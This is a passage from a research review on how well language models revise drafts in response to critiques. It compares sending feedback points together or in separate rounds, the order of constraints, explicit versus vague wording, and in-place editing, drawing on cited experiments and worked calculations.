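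These results seem to clash with the summary-revision experiment, where fresh sessions did slightly better than a full history. But those fresh sessions still showed the model its complete current draft, and each round addressed a different quality. The experiment also used a much smaller model, which may have been more easily distracted by a long conversation.

### Five points together or five rounds of one?

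A worked example shows how often later revisions must undo earlier fixes to cancel the benefit of concentrating on one point at a time. Suppose a critique has five points, and the model fixes each one 80% of the time when given them all together and 95% of the time when given them one at a time. When the points are given one at a time, each later revision undoes each earlier fix with probability *u*. The editor raises each point only once, and all fixes and reversals are independent.

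Sent together, the five points produce an average of 5 × 0.8 = 4 fixes, and the model fixes all five in 0.8⁵ = 33% of cases. For the separate rounds,

average number fixed = 0.95 × [1 + (1 − *u*) + (1 − *u*)² + (1 − *u*)³ + (1 − *u*)⁴]

chance that all five are fixed = 0.95⁵ × (1 − *u*)¹⁰

The exponent is 10 because the first fix has to survive four later rounds, the second three, the third two and the fourth one.

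| Delivery | Chance that a round undoes an earlier fix | Average fixed, out of 5 | All five fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, one round | – | 4.0 | 33% |
| Five separate rounds | 0% | 4.8 | 77% |
| Five separate rounds | 2% | 4.6 | 63% |
| Five separate rounds | 5% | 4.3 | 46% |
| Five separate rounds | 10% | 3.9 | 27% |
| Five separate rounds | 20% | 3.2 | 8% |
| Five separate rounds | 30% | 2.6 | 2% |

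Separate rounds are better if each round undoes less than about 8% of the earlier fixes. Above about 9%, a single message is better by both measures, even though the model is much more likely to fix a point it receives alone.

Measured rates fall on both sides of this threshold. Sonar's results at turn 4 are consistent with it meeting 90% of new requests and undoing about 30% of the earlier fixes in each later round. On Yen and colleagues' specialist-knowledge tasks, the best later attempt failed only 2.1% of the criteria that the first attempt had met. This figure understates how much the models broke, because it excludes their other later attempts.

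Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, show how much the answer can depend on the counting method. They had two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, write configuration code for cloud services and revise it for up to five rounds using the results of automatic checks. In 24.8% of 4,440 repair steps, at least one security check that had passed now failed. But a check can apply to several parts of the code, and it counted as failed if at least one part stopped passing. When the researchers counted only checks that had passed everywhere and then failed everywhere, the share was 5.2%.

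Neither percentage can be used directly in the formula, because a step counts as harmful even if it breaks only one check out of many. Also, 36.6% of the failures in the broader count later corrected themselves, whereas the worked example assumes that a lost fix never comes back. That assumption makes the separate rounds look somewhat worse than they might be in practice.

The example also gives the model five revisions when the points are sent separately but only one when they are sent together. Suppose the editor sends all five points, checks the result and sends a second message with any that remain. If the model again fixes each of these points 80% of the time and undoes each earlier fix 10% of the time, it completes the whole list in 66% of cases. That is twice the rate for one round and well above the 27% for five separate rounds. Lee and colleagues' guided refinement works essentially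 this way.

The assumed gap between 95% and 80% may also overstate the benefit of separate rounds. Chen and colleagues' agents met about 90% of requests whether a message contained one or four. If agents do no better when they handle one point at a time, separate rounds can at best match a single message, and only if no later round undoes an earlier fix.

### Choosing between them

Giving the points together makes most sense when they affect the same passage or compete for space, as the word limit and the missing facts do in the canal entry. The model can then look for a version that satisfies them all. GitHub's advice to submit review comments to its coding agent as one batch is sensible because an agent that starts on the first comment may build something that the fifth rules out.

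Some corrections should come first because they change what the other comments refer to. For example, an editor who wants a report reorganised has little reason to comment on individual sentences until that is done. Separate rounds are also reasonable when the points concern independent parts of the work and a reliable method, such as a set of tests, is used to check the earlier fixes each time. A very long critique might also be worth splitting, since models often follow each instruction less reliably as a list grows, but the direct comparisons didn't include critiques with dozens of separate points.

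No experiment has yet settled this question for current models. Yun and colleagues used a small model from 2024, and Nathani and colleagues used models from 2023. Yen and colleagues tested newer models but never gave them the same critique both all at once and one point at a time. A fair test would give a current model the same draft and the same list of five, ten or twenty points, either together or one per round. Both conditions would have the same number of revisions, and every point would be checked at the end. The test could also include batches of three or four points, which may work better than either extreme.

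## Does the order of the points decide which are fixed?

When a model receives all the points in one message, their order seems to make little difference, and there is no good evidence that the model is more likely to fix the first one. Order matters more when the points arrive over several rounds. Later points then tend to stay fixed more often, because fewer revisions follow that could undo the fixes.

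Only one published experiment seems to have shuffled the feedback in a critique, so most of the evidence on order comes from instruction lists.

### Shuffling the feedback on a summary

Yun and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with the feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in different orders. In one set-up, each summary got a random order. In each of three others, one quality always came last and the other two preceded it in random order. Llama 3.1 8B again wrote the revisions, using the better feedback. Completeness changed the most:

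| Delivery | Random order | Faithfulness last | Completeness last | Conciseness last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quality per round, fresh session | 59.1 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| One quality per round, with memory | 59.3 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 58.4 |
| All at once | 61.3 | 60.6 | 60.7 | 59.8 |

In fresh sessions, completeness scored 7.9 points higher when it came last than when conciseness came last. Yun and colleagues conclude that later qualities have too much influence on the result. But faithfulness and conciseness gained almost nothing from coming last, so the cause may be only that a later conciseness round deletes newly added facts, as seems to have happened in the fixed-order runs.

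The set-up with faithfulness last can test this. Completeness never comes last there, but conciseness follows it in only half the runs. If last place mattered, completeness should score about 55, as it does when conciseness comes last. If a later conciseness round did the damage, completeness should score halfway between 55.3 and 63.2, or about 59.3, which is close to the actual score of 59.0. With memory, the results fit a last-place advantage better, since completeness scored about the same whichever of the other two qualities came last.

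When the model received all the feedback at once, no score varied by more than 1.9 points, and some of that was noise. The random set-up uses the same six orders as the other three combined, so its scores should match their average, but they were 0.6 to 1.0 points higher.

These results don't support the idea that the first point is the most likely to be fixed. With all the feedback in one prompt, each quality scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher when it came last than it did on average in the two set-ups where another quality came last. In those two set-ups it came first about half the time, so a strong advantage for the first point would have made its average there higher than its score in last place.

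The experiment shuffled blocks of feedback, though, and one block could list several missing facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first fact in a block was more likely to be added than the fourth.

### When the hard constraints come first

Order has larger effects in some tests of instruction lists. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found that models satisfied more constraints when the hardest came first. They took 200 writing tasks, made ten sets of seven constraints for each, and put every set in 12 orders, making 24,000 prompts. The constraints included word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and a requirement to answer in a particular language. A program checked the answers. The six models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024 or earlier.

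*The SIFo Benchmark* (2024) had already included a small test of order, with difficulty ranked by hand. Zeng and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how often a model failed each type of constraint. They then described each order with an index based on pairs of constraints. A pair agrees with the hard-to-easy order if the harder constraint comes first.

index = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

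Suppose the editor lists four points about the canal entry from easiest to hardest: the year, the missing facts, the tone and the word limit. All six pairs disagree, so the index is −1. Reversing the list raises the index to 1. If only the year and the missing facts are swapped in the original list, one pair agrees and five disagree, so the index is −0.67.

The researchers either put the task and all seven constraints in one prompt, or gave the model the bare task first and then one constraint per round, counting only its final answer. The table shows the percentage of constraints that Llama 3 8B satisfied at the two extremes of the index.

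| Constraint | One message, easy first | One message, hard first | Rounds, easy first | Rounds, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a given language | 28 | 67 | 64 | 71 |
| No commas | 23 | 53 | 54 | 70 |
| Length | 28 | 30 | 63 | 44 |
| Capital or small letters | 50 | 59 | 63 | 64 |
| Keywords | 69 | 77 | 58 | 85 |
| Format, such as bullet points or a title | 71 | 78 | 22 | 81 |
| Closing phrase or quotation marks around the answer | 63 | 57 | 11 | 73 |
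| Content, such as a postscript | 81 | 75 | 17 | 87 |
| **All constraints** | **53** | **61** | **44** | **71** |
| **Answers that satisfied all seven** | **2.0** | **3.5** | **0.8** | **4.0** |

When all the constraints were in one message, putting the hard ones first raised the overall rate by nearly eight points. That is more than noise, because three runs with different orders but the same index of −0.05 differed by less than 1.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B gained about five points. For Llama 3 70B, order made a clear difference only when the list grew to nine constraints.

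The language requirement and the ban on commas made up a seventh of all the constraints but produced nearly two-thirds of Llama 3 8B's improvement, as calculated from the published rates. The model's performance on length constraints barely changed, and it did worse on two of the easier types. A reviewer whose comments don't resemble either of those two requirements might see little benefit from this order.

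Over several rounds, the model satisfied easy constraints far more often when they came late. It satisfied 87% of the content constraints in hard-to-easy order, which tended to put them near the end, but only 17% in the reverse order. A postscript added in an early round can be lost in any later rewrite. The model also satisfied length constraints, which are hard, more often when they came late (63% compared with 44%). This resembles the loss of completeness in Yun and colleagues' fresh sessions.

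When the hard constraints came first, sending the constraints in separate rounds worked better than sending them in a single message, by 71% to 61%, although the share of complete answers was almost the same. Sending everything together usually works better, and it did so by nine points when the easy constraints came first.

### Place and difficulty are different things

The benefit of hard-to-easy order doesn't mean the first constraint always has an advantage. If coming first helped every constraint equally, the order wouldn't change the average, because some constraint always comes first.

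Suppose a model satisfies a hard constraint 40% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and coming first adds five percentage points to either. The average is 67.5% in both orders. If coming first instead adds 30 points to the hard constraint and five to the easy one, the average is 80% with the hard one first and 67.5% with the easy one first. The order affects the average only if position matters more for some constraints than for others, or if one constraint changes how the model handles the next. Zeng and colleagues link the preference for hard constraints first to how much attention the model pays to the constraints.

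It is also easy to conclude wrongly that order matters. If people tend to begin their critiques with simple corrections, like the year in the canal entry, the first point will have the highest fix rate even if its position has no effect.

### Does an early place help on short lists?

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a prompt and how often models followed it. They gave five open-weight models 538 prompts with up to ten instructions each, and shuffled the instructions at random. They were looking for "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which models use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in between. The models generally followed the middle instructions no less often than the first or last.

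The models made enough mistakes for a large effect of order to show. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed only 66% of instructions in lists of ten. But with 538 instructions at each position in the list, a rate of 66% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

Vasileva also shuffled the constraints and found an average correlation of only 0.029 between place and success, ignoring its direction. The direction varied with the length of the list. Early constraints did better in lists of five and ten, while late ones did better in lists of three and eleven. Vasileva calls these correlations negligible, but when each outcome is either a pass or a fail, a small correlation can correspond to a noticeable gap. For a list of *k* constraints, a straight-line trend gives

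gap between first and last ≈ *r* × *s* × (*k* − 1) / *d*

where *r* is the correlation, *s* is the standard deviation of the outcomes (about 0.5 when half of them are passes) and *d* is the standard deviation of the places. For lists of five, where the correlation was strongest at 0.073, the gap is 0.073 × 0.5 × 4 / 1.41, or about ten percentage points in favour of the first constraint. For lists of three, it is five or six points in favour of the last. A correlation of 0.029 in a list of seven means a gap of about four points.

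At least part of the difference is more likely to be due to chance than to models really favouring early constraints in lists of five and late ones in lists of three. Vasileva shuffled each list only once and gave the same prompts to all 15 models, so if harder constraints happened to land near the end, they would have lowered the success rate there for every model.

Averages across models can also hide opposite order effects. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) asked models to write a text containing 3 to 20 required words, and listed the same words in different orders. A word's position affected every model. According to Kutomanov's review, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included early words more often, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B included late ones more often.

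The effect of order also depends on the kind of request. In that test, Llama 3 8B was more likely to include required words that came late, but in Zeng and colleagues' single messages it followed the ban on commas more than twice as often when hard constraints came first. A model can add a required word at any point in its response, whereas a single comma breaks the ban.

### Hundreds of instructions

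Early instructions have a clearer advantage on much longer lists. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measures this in IFScale, the test with up to 500 required words, by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means models missed late words more often than early ones. The ratio generally peaked at around 150 to 200 words, then fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models on lists of more than 300.

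Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that models follow early instructions more often than later ones when a list starts to get too long for them, but miss instructions throughout the list when it is far too long. Their measure, the error rate in the last third of the list divided by the error rate in the first third, may explain some of this pattern. When a model misses most of the instructions, this ratio can't be large, because the error rate in the last third can't exceed 100%.

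A high ratio doesn't always mean a large difference in success, either. With 100 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.67 and GPT-4o had 1.42, but Claude missed 5% of the words while GPT-4o missed 51%. If each model's miss rate for the middle third of the list was halfway between its rates for the other two, Claude included about 97% of early words and 92% of late ones, a gap of five points, while GPT-4o included about 58% and 40%, a gap of 18 points.

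We can learn almost nothing about short critiques from the results for ten words, because the models made too few errors for the ratios to be meaningful. Of the 23 models and settings in the full results, 15 included every word in all five reports, and none of the others missed more than four words in total. With 50 words, the weaker models had already begun to favour early ones, and GPT-4o had a ratio of 1.67, but most critiques raise far fewer than 50 points.

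The peak at 150 to 200 words also comes from tests of 2025 models. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), and the newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when the list had 5,000. A model that includes every word can't favour one part of the list, so any similar peak in these models must come with much longer lists.

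### Can a better arrangement prevent incomplete answers?

Vasileva concludes that no arrangement of constraints prevents a collapse in the share of answers that satisfy every constraint when the list is long. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that order can raise the share of constraints satisfied. Even with their best order for a single message, only 3.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers satisfied every constraint.

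Vasileva's evidence is weaker against the claim that hard-to-easy order helps at all. Seven constraints can appear in 5,040 orders, and only one runs from hardest to easiest, so random shuffling almost never produces it. The correlation between position and success also averages over hard and easy constraints. If an early position helped the hard ones and hurt the easy ones, the correlation could be close to zero even though hard-to-easy order would help.

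### Rotating the points

To separate place from difficulty, an experimenter can put the same points in every place. With four points, four versions of the critique are enough:

| Version | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year | Missing facts | Word limit | Tone |
| B | Missing facts | Tone | Year | Word limit |
| C | Tone | Word limit | Missing facts | Year |
| D | Word limit | Year | Tone | Missing facts |

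The model revises the same draft once for each version of the critique, starting afresh each time. Across the versions, each point appears once in each position, so each position's average fix rate covers the same points equally, and differences in difficulty cancel out.

In the table, each point comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which matters if acting on one point makes the next easier or harder. Moving the first point to the end each time would also put every point in every place, but the tone complaint would directly follow the missing facts in three of the four versions. The points must also make sense in any order, so none can begin with "also" or refer to the one above.

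If the model fixes about 90% of points, the experiment would need roughly 560 revisions, or 140 drafts with four versions each, to detect a gap of five percentage points between the first and last places. That many revisions would give an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A gap of ten percentage points would take about a quarter as many.

Grading can create its own position effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some models acting as judges favour the first position in a rubric and others the last. If a judge reads the points in the same order as the reviser, its position bias looks like the reviser's. Grading each point separately avoids this, and shuffling the points before grading stops the judge from consistently favouring points from one part of the critique.

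### Critiques of three to ten points

The evidence doesn't support a rule that models fix the first point and neglect the rest when a critique of this length comes in a single message. Order may change the chance that a model fixes a particular point by several percentage points, and by much more for some requests to small, older models. Whether an earlier position helps or hurts depends on the model and the request, so coming first is a poor predictor of whether a point was fixed.

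Putting the hardest points first is reasonable, since it takes no extra effort and helped several models in Zeng and colleagues' tests. But an editor often can't tell in advance which points will be hard for a model, and Vasileva's results for newer models show no general benefit from putting a point early.

When the points go out in separate rounds, the early ones need the most checking at the end.

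## Do the wording and layout of the critique matter?

Models fix more problems when a critique names each problem and its fix than when it is vague. Making the correction directly in the draft can work even better. Whether the points appear as a numbered list or as a paragraph seems to matter much less, although most of the evidence on layout comes from instruction lists.

Besides the order of the points, a critic controls their layout, explicitness and placement. The critic can write the points as a numbered list, a paragraph, or text with markup such as headings and bold type. The critique can name the failed requirement or only hint at it. The correction can come in a separate message or at the faulty spot in the draft.

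Wording and layout tend to change together. An editor who turns a rambling paragraph into a numbered list has to decide what each complaint is, so the list may work better only because it is more explicit.

### Lists, paragraphs and tables

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while obeying 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The rules appeared in Markdown (a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold type), as the same lines in plain text, as prose or as a table. A program checked the essays.

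The next table shows the percentage of rules each model followed in Markdown minus the percentage it followed in plain text. A negative number means the model followed more rules in plain text.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −0.8 |
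| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

The lists of 10 and 20 rules are closest in length to a critique, and the gaps between layouts at those lengths are tiny. At ten rules, each layout had only 400 rule checks per model, so even a gap of three points could be chance. The test could have missed a small benefit, which would add up over a whole list.

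Four of the five models followed rules written in prose about as well as rules listed on plain lines, with gaps of about one point at 40 and 80 rules. But with 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain lines, and 15 points lower with a table. In many of these cases it wrote no essay, only what looked like the end of its own check of the rules. The layout therefore seems to have triggered a malfunction in this model rather than made the rules harder to follow.

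Eliav also moved the whole list between the user's message and the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. At 160 rules, putting the list in the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1, but lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and Qwen 27B's by 1.8. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

All of these rules were instructions for writing a new text, not critiques of a draft. A list might help a reviser by keeping neighbouring points apart, but that effect can't be tested with essays written from scratch.

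### Emphasis and reminders

An editor who worries that the model will overlook a point may put it in capitals or repeat it at the end. Mittal (2026) tested both together in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*. The study uses the idea of prospective memory, psychology's term for remembering to do something later.

Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 90 writing prompts, each with one formatting request that a program could check, such as avoiding commas. They met 86% to 89% of the requests. Mittal then added unrelated work to each prompt: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Compliance fell by between 1.1 and 19.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the added task. The range in the paper's summary is 2% to 21%.

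Adding an arithmetic problem reduced compliance most for requests about the end of the response. DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' rates fell by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Each kind of request had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every word, whereas a request about the ending has lost influence by the time the model gets there. Some of the failures have a simpler explanation in how the responses were scored. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini finished the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program marked this as a failure, but many readers would say the model had followed the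 instructions.

Mittal read 187 failures and sorted them into five categories. About 90% fell into four categories in which the model met the request in one part of the response but not in another. A model could respond to a critique in a similar way. If an editor complains about the tone of a report, the model may fix only the paragraph that prompted the complaint, unless the editor makes clear that the complaint applies to the whole report.

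To test emphasis, Mittal put the formatting request under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than it had been without any added task. But the new prompts also dropped the original writing task, which left only one piece of writing the request could apply to, so the emphasis may explain only part of the increase.

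A second experiment better isolates the effect of the reminder by using prompts with one, two, three or five formatting requests, with or without a closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that met every request by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With 120 prompts per model in each condition, gains this small could be due to chance. Results for particular combinations ranged from 30 percentage points better to 30 worse with the reminder, but each combination had only ten prompts. Adding a reminder takes an editor almost no effort, but there is little evidence that a general one gets models to address points they would otherwise neglect when a critique raises several.

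### Naming the problem or hinting at it

The evidence on explicitness is much stronger. Yen and colleagues tested five models on 30 specialist-knowledge tasks under four conditions. In the first two, the models received feedback from a critic that could see the grading rubric or from one that could not. In the third, they learned only that their attempt had failed. In the fourth, they made fresh attempts without any feedback. The table shows what percentage of the criteria that the first attempt failed were met by the best later attempt.

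| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only of failure | Critic without rubric | Critic with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| **All five** | **36.5** | **34.4** | **36.8** | **73.8** |

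On average, a critique from a critic without the rubric helped no more than starting again. The models may still have acted on the critique. A critic who doesn't know the requirements will raise some problems that don't count and miss some that do, so a model could fix every point in the critique and still fail most of the criteria.

Suppose the critique names a share *c* of the failed criteria, and the model repairs a share *f* of those and a share *g* of the rest. Then

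share repaired = *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

If a model repairs 90% of the criteria that a critique names (its per-point fix rate) and 35% of the others, it repairs about 85% of all criteria when the critique names nine in ten, but only 46% when the critique names two in ten.

Which problems a critic raised seems to have mattered more than how it phrased them. Both critics gave DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini questions rather than instructions, but the models' repair rates were 28 to 42 points higher with the critic that had the rubric. A pointed question can reveal the requirement, as when GPT-5.2 asked itself whether its podcast review followed a three-level labeling scheme.

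*In-Place Feedback* compares comments that only identify an error with comments that also suggest a fix. GPT-5-mini, which could see the correct answers, wrote both kinds of comments on the work of two small models, and its suggested fixes did not reveal the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the last of ten turns when the comments were sent as ordinary messages.

| Model and test | First answer | Error identified | Error identified and fix suggested |
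|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, competition mathematics | 49 | 67 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 4B, graduate-level science | 6 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level science | 10 | 16 | 46 |

On the science questions, telling the models where the error was helped a little, but suggesting a fix helped far more, probably because the fix contained knowledge that such small models lacked. An editor who writes "The canal opened in 1869" likewise gives the model the date, so it doesn't need to know it already or look it up.

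Stronger models need less help. On the programming test HumanEval Pro, Yen and colleagues measured how many tasks each model solved within five attempts:

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only of failure | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

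Claude Sonnet 4.6 could often work out what was wrong when told only that its code had failed, whereas Qwen3 Coder Flash did not benefit from that feedback. Even when the feedback includes the failed tests, the model must still infer what to change. On one faulty task, excluded from these scores, the tests called a function by a name that was missing from the task and appeared in the feedback only as part of a failed test. Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash identified the mismatch in its fourth attempt but attributed it to a copying error in the task and kept the old name. A plain request to rename the function would have left less to infer, but nobody tried one.

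Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they planted faults in good answers. One such fault removed the condition that limited a delete command to inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%.

### Explicit but short

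An explicit critique can be short. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models, none larger than about 27 billion parameters, translate sentences from parliamentary records and comment on their own and one another's translations. Another model rewrote each comment in a short and a detailed version, with instructions to keep the same score, main issue and recommendation. The short versions were about 45% as long as the original comments. The model that produced each translation then revised it using one of the two versions.

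The short comments led to better translations than the detailed ones in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair. On an automatic quality scale, translations averaged 83.3 after short comments and 80.7 after detailed ones. But the unrevised translations averaged 83.5, so the advantage of short comments was mostly that they did little harm. Revising without any feedback gave slightly better results than not revising.

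The scale rates the whole translation, so these averages don't show how many of the named errors the models fixed. The critics were also small models working without a reference translation, and some of their advice was probably wrong. Explaining bad advice in detail may do more damage than stating it briefly. At least for small translation models, the experiment supports cutting qualifications and background from a comment, but not the recommendation. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the comments as labelled fields and as a single paragraph, but they single out the effect of detail.

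### Marking the faulty spot

*In-Place Feedback* proposes a method in which the user edits the mistake in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues writing from the corrected text. GPT-5-mini simulated the user in most of the experiments.

The clearest measurements come from logic puzzles in which the model fills a grid, for example with the name of the person in each house. A typical piece of feedback is "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers call their measure the feedback acceptance ratio:

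acceptance = flagged cells corrected in the next answer / all flagged cells

If the feedback flags four wrong cells and the next answer corrects three, acceptance is 75%. This is a clean per-point fix rate, because each point concerns one cell with one right value, which a program can check.

When the feedback came in ordinary messages, acceptance fell as the conversation went on, most sharply between turns 5 and 9, although the models kept more than 90% of the cells that were already right. Acceptance in the later turns was higher with in-place edits, but still not perfect, because the models often returned to a corrected cell while reasoning and overwrote it.

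The feedback normally covered up to four errors per turn, but in other runs it covered two or every wrong cell. When it covered every wrong cell, in-place edits led to correct grids in far fewer turns than messages did. But the researchers only compared editing with messaging, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model accepts a smaller share of corrections when it gets more of them. The two- and four-error runs also favoured the most critical errors. A fair test would flag randomly chosen errors, as Chen and colleagues did with their research reports.

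Another experiment separates the effect of the edit from the effect of continuing. In the middle column of this table, the model received the edited draft in a new message and could still see the whole conversation. The figures are percentages of problems solved by the last turn.

| Test and model | Comment in a message | Edited draft in a message | Model continues from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
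| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Science, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Science, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Sending the edited draft produced most of the gain on the science questions, while letting the model continue from the edit produced most of the gain on mathematics. Most commercial providers didn't support continuing from an edit at the time of the study.

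Neither column tests placement alone, however. GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, writes its corrections into the draft, and the small model only has to keep them. A comment pinned to a line of code on GitHub shows where the problem is but leaves the repair to the agent. Isolating the effect of placement would require pinning a comment to the faulty sentence in one condition and sending the identical comment separately in the other. GPT-5-mini also made appropriate edits only 40.6% of the time on Gemma's mathematics, so a careful human editor might get better results with the method.

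Fifteen researchers tried in-place editing and messages on summaries of papers they knew. They rated in-place editing higher on all five questions, including satisfaction with the result and fatigue, and rated a mixture of the two highest. Many restructured the summary by message and then polished the details by hand. In-place editing became tedious when there were many small things to remove, which is a drawback for long critiques.

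### Grouping points into themes

A long critique might be easier to act on if it grouped related points under a few headings. In the closest test, *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) as research agents on 50 questions. After each draft, GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the criteria that the report had passed and failed, then wrote advice organised around two or three research themes. It was told not to repeat the criteria.

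An agent was advised that the regulation section of its report on detecting deepfakes read like a policy summary and needed the original legal texts. The next version gave the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and the date by which companies must comply.

After one round of such advice, the agents met 35% to 40% of the criteria they had failed, compared with 15% to 26% when they reviewed their own reports without guidance. The advice worked best for breadth and depth of analysis, where they met 59% to 64% of the failed criteria, and less well for factual accuracy, where they met 28% to 33%. The advice deliberately left out presentation, but the agents still met 30% to 34% of the failed criteria for it, so rewriting a report evidently fixes some problems by chance.

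These rates are far below the roughly 90% that Chen and colleagues found for individual requests, but the comparison is biased against the themes. Chen and colleagues counted only the requests in the message, while Sabharwal and colleagues counted every failed criterion. The themes also left the agents to work out the details, so the feedback was less explicit as well as grouped. Sabharwal and colleagues leave a direct comparison with criterion-by-criterion feedback to future work. That comparison would need to use the same explicit points in both conditions, with headings in only one.

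### One critique written two ways

The editor of the canal entry might have put the four complaints like this:

> This is a nice start, but I'm not sure about the date, and children will want to know more about where the canal is and how big it is. It's also a bit chatty for an encyclopedia and rather long for the space we have.

Or like this:

1. First sentence: change 1896 to 1869.
2. Second sentence: add that the canal runs through Egypt and is 193 kilometres long.
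3. Whole entry: make the tone formal, replacing phrases such as "slog" and "a ton of fuel".
4. Whole entry: cut it to 40 words or fewer.

The explicit wording is the best-supported improvement. With the paragraph, the model has to find the right year, infer which facts the children would want and interpret "rather long". The list specifies all three in fewer words than a full explanation would take.

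Less evidence supports including the locations. A model hardly needs help finding the only date in a three-sentence entry, though it might in a long report. Writing "whole entry" is a sensible precaution because the models in Mittal's study often applied a request to only part of a response.

There is little reason to think that numbering the requests helps the model. Going by Eliav's results, most models would probably do about as well if the editor put the same explicit requests in a paragraph ("In the first sentence, change 1896 to 1869, and in the second, add…"). Numbering is still useful to the editor, who can tick off each point when the revision comes back.

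## Why are some problems left unfixed?

Models probably leave critique points unfixed for several reasons, and studies don't yet show how much each one contributes. A point may have too little influence on the text the model writes. It may be hard to act on, or it may conflict with another point. The model may also keep its original answer even after reading a clear correction. The evidence is strongest for difficulty and weakest for influence, which researchers have measured in only one small model.

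Chance can explain some misses, since a model that fixes each point 90% of the time will often miss one in a long list. But if chance explained all of them, the misses would vary from one attempt to the next. Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a prompt as solved if any of the five answers followed every instruction. Where retries helped most, the success rate rose by 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if failures were independent across attempts. The five answers were nearly always different texts, yet they tended to fail on the same prompts, so certain prompts must be consistently hard for the models.

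### Does the model overlook some points?

If models leave some problems unfixed because they overlook them, those points should have little influence on the revision, and increasing a point's influence should make the model more likely to fix it. Zeng and colleagues looked for such a link between a point's influence and whether the model acts on it in Llama 3 8B, using lists of instructions rather than critiques.

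Their measure relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If an instruction token matters, removing it should make the model's answer less probable:

importance = *p*(answer token, given the full text so far) − *p*(answer token, given the same text without the instruction token)

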